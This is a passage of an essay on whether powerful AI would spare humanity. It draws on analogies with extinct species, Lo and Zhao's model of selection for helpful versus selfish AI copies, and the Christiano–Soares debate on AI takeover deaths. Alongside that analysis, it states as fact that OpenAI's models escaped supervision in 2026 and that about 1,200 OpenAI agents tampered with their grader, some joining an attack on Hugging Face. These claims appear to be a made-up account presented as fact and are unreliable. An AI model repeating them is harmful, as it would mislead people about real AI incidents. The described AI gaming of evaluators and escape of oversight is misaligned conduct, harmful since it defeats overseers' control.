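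The airline example also assumes that customers notice the harm and mind it. Passengers notice crashes, but a company whose AI quietly breaks a rule on its behalf may not notice, and may not mind if the harm falls on someone else. The breeders who selected hens for laying eggs unintentionally got aggressive hens, so how well domestication protects people depends on what breeders select for. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could deliberately breed lethal AIs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs that "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human control, could be a grave danger. OpenAI's models escaped supervision for a time in 2026, but people still decided which models to train and release, so the models hadn't gone feral in this sense.

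Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave aside the argument that almost any goal gives reasons to acquire resources. The comparison with human treatment of other species depends more on that argument than on a drive for dominance. The moa hunters had no need to dominate birds. A thoroughly domesticated AI with a large enough task could still compete with people for electricity or land.

### When helping people pays

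The English novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when this would be true. In the model, each copy of an AI system either spends all its resources on making more copies or diverts a share *c* of them to doing something useful for people. Lo and Zhao call the useful behaviour aligned, whatever the system's goals may be.

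A thriving human population is good for every AI system that relies on people, including those that do nothing for it, so general goodwill gives helpful systems no advantage over selfish ones. They can gain an advantage when something breaks. Copies of one system share software and data centres, so a single failure can disable them all, and people then choose which to restore. Let *p* be the probability of such a failure in each cycle of training and use. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and mistakenly restore a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *R* be a copy's ability to recover without people, as a fraction of what human help adds. If *s* is above one half, selection favours at least some helpful behaviour when

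*p*/*c* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *R*) / (2*s* − 1)

The left side is large when failures are common and helping takes few resources, because helping then works like insurance. The right side grows as people make more mistakes and as systems get better at recovering alone, because both let selfish copies survive without helping.

Suppose a failure happens in 2 percent of cycles and helping uses 10 percent of a copy's resources. If people never make mistakes and copies can't recover alone, selection favours a system in which 20 percent of copies help. If people are wrong 5 percent of the time, the share falls to about 15 percent. If copies can also recover a tenth as well alone as with human help, it falls to about 4 percent, and if they can recover more than roughly 13 percent as well, no copies help.

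Rewards in normal times work much better. If a rewarded copy receives extra resources worth a fraction *B* of its usual output, selection favours helping in every copy when (2*s* − 1) × *B* is at least *c*. With the same 5 percent error rate, a reward of about 11 percent of usual output is enough.

Some helpful behaviour may still be too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that selfish copies harm people, and that AI affects people more as it becomes more abundant. If a selfish copy does as much harm as a helpful one does good, and AI's influence can grow without limit, more than half the copies must help. The 20 percent in the example would then leave the human population shrinking towards zero, provided AI could outgrow people without their help. If AI can't recover without people, it can't drive their numbers to zero in this model, because it collapses as they decline.

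That protection may not last. Systems can put resources into recovering without human help, or become too numerous for human help to make a difference. People may also stop trying to distinguish helpful systems from selfish ones, because everyone benefits from that work but only some people do it, as with the ten boats. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of one case with identical starting conditions and different random failures. In 52 percent of them, enough helpful behaviour evolved within ten human generations to keep the human population growing.

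Punishing selfish systems favours real helpfulness only if the penalty is neither too small nor too large. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces a copy's offspring by 10 percent, pretending to help reduces them by 15 percent, and evaluators make mistakes 10 percent of the time. Real helpfulness wins if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a selfish copy's offspring. Above that, pretending wins, because helpful copies are sometimes penalised by mistake and pretenders never are. As a real case of gaming an evaluation, Lo and Zhao cite the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that spent much of their effort in 2026 on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

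Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody can yet measure most of the quantities. The model also can't show that selfish AI would harm people, because it assumes this. It does show why being useful is an unreliable defence. The moa were useful to the settlers as food, but the settlers could eat fish instead once the moa had gone.

Horses are a closer parallel. Butler also predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". When cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell sharply. Soares notes that the horses that no longer had an economic use remained because some people like having them around.

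### How much concern would be enough

Paul Christiano replied to Soares that an AI would need to care about people only slightly to spare them. He guesses that killing everyone would increase a powerful AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. People routinely spend a larger share of their resources than that on things they hardly care about. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and one keen birdwatcher may give more than that to a wildlife charity. Christiano concludes that even a faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh the value of those resources.

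Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but such an AI might then build an improved version and discard the originals. People who set out to preserve a wilderness might similarly redesign it so that its animals no longer suffered.

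The two continued the argument under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano answered that most people trying to help a weaker creature would notice if it hated their plan and would try something else. It doesn't take a subtle understanding of someone's wishes to see that they don't want to die. Soares moved some way towards this view and came to think it more likely that an AI would keep people alive but change them in ways they wouldn't have chosen.

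Other readers doubted that human kindness was as reassuring as Christiano suggested. One said they would spend much of their own money to end factory farming but wouldn't mind a future without chickens, so caring about living animals needn't mean wanting their species to continue. Another asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of cruelty. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in harmful ways, but said he was disputing only the claim that it wouldn't care about them at all.

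He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, mostly for reasons other than indifference. AIs at war with one another might be unable to risk even a few days' delay, and a fairly weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to defeat them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly argues that a large fraction of people would probably die but that complete extinction is unlikely.

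The vaquita shows why a little concern may not be enough. People have spent far more than a trillionth of the world's output on saving it, but those who care most about it aren't the ones setting the nets that kill it. Christiano's argument applies best to an AI that makes the decision alone and has plenty to spare. Suppose that by waiting a month, such an AI would lose a billionth of the resources it could ever have, while an AI racing an equal rival would lose half. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for human survival would wait in the first case but not in the second. If so, the number of AIs competing for power could matter as much as how kind each of them is.

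### Where concern for other species comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks human kindness resulted from many accidents that AI won't share. In Christiano's summary, these include the need to trade favours, the difficulty of keeping exact track of kin and debts, and living mostly among allies. People also understand one another through empathy, and religion reinforced some of their kindness. Natural selection had too little time to remove this kindness after people became clever enough to calculate their interests directly.

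Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. If kindness has so many separate causes, it is unlikely to be rare, and other kinds of mind may have causes of their own. AI systems learn from what people write, and developers reward them for treating people well. He finds one argument for pessimism persuasive. Developers keep training an AI as it gets cleverer, so the training could remove kindness wherever it was a disadvantage. Hendrycks's unscrupulous companies would train AIs that way. But humans are the only known case, so neither writer has much basis for saying how often kindness appears.

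Part of human concern for other species is learned, as the quick change in European attitudes to wolves shows. An AI trained on human writing encounters the ideas that changed people's minds, though it could understand them without adopting them. Some readers of Soares's post suspect that even people would lose this concern after long reflection, and might want to replace existing creatures with better ones. Christiano doubts this.

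### Which parts of the record apply to AI

AI doesn't eat, so it has no direct counterpart to the taste for meat that led people to hunt large, slow-breeding animals. It doesn't need farmland either, but it does need electricity, metals, cooling and somewhere to put its machines. It could find some of these in deserts or eventually in space, which would leave more room for people than people have left for many other species.

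However, human bodily needs have also protected other species. People need breathable air, clean water and a mild climate, so they have reason to stop short of destroying them, and most animals benefit. Machines can work without any of these. Christiano thinks a climate ruined as a by-product of very rapid industrialisation is a much more plausible danger than an AI that blocks out the sun.

The parts of the record that don't depend on biology are more relevant to AI. Hunters with other food didn't need to stop when moa became scarce. Similarly, an AI that could run its own power stations wouldn't need to keep people alive to run them. Competing AIs could also harm people much as shoppers harm freshwater mussels, through pollution or rising demand for land, even if none of the AIs would have chosen that result.

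Human treatment of other species has no parallel for people's position as the makers of AI. Developers choose what to reward in training and can test the result, whereas gorillas had no influence over how human motives developed. People also still control the electricity and hardware that AI systems run on, but in Lo and Zhao's model this control matters less as the systems get better at recovering without help.
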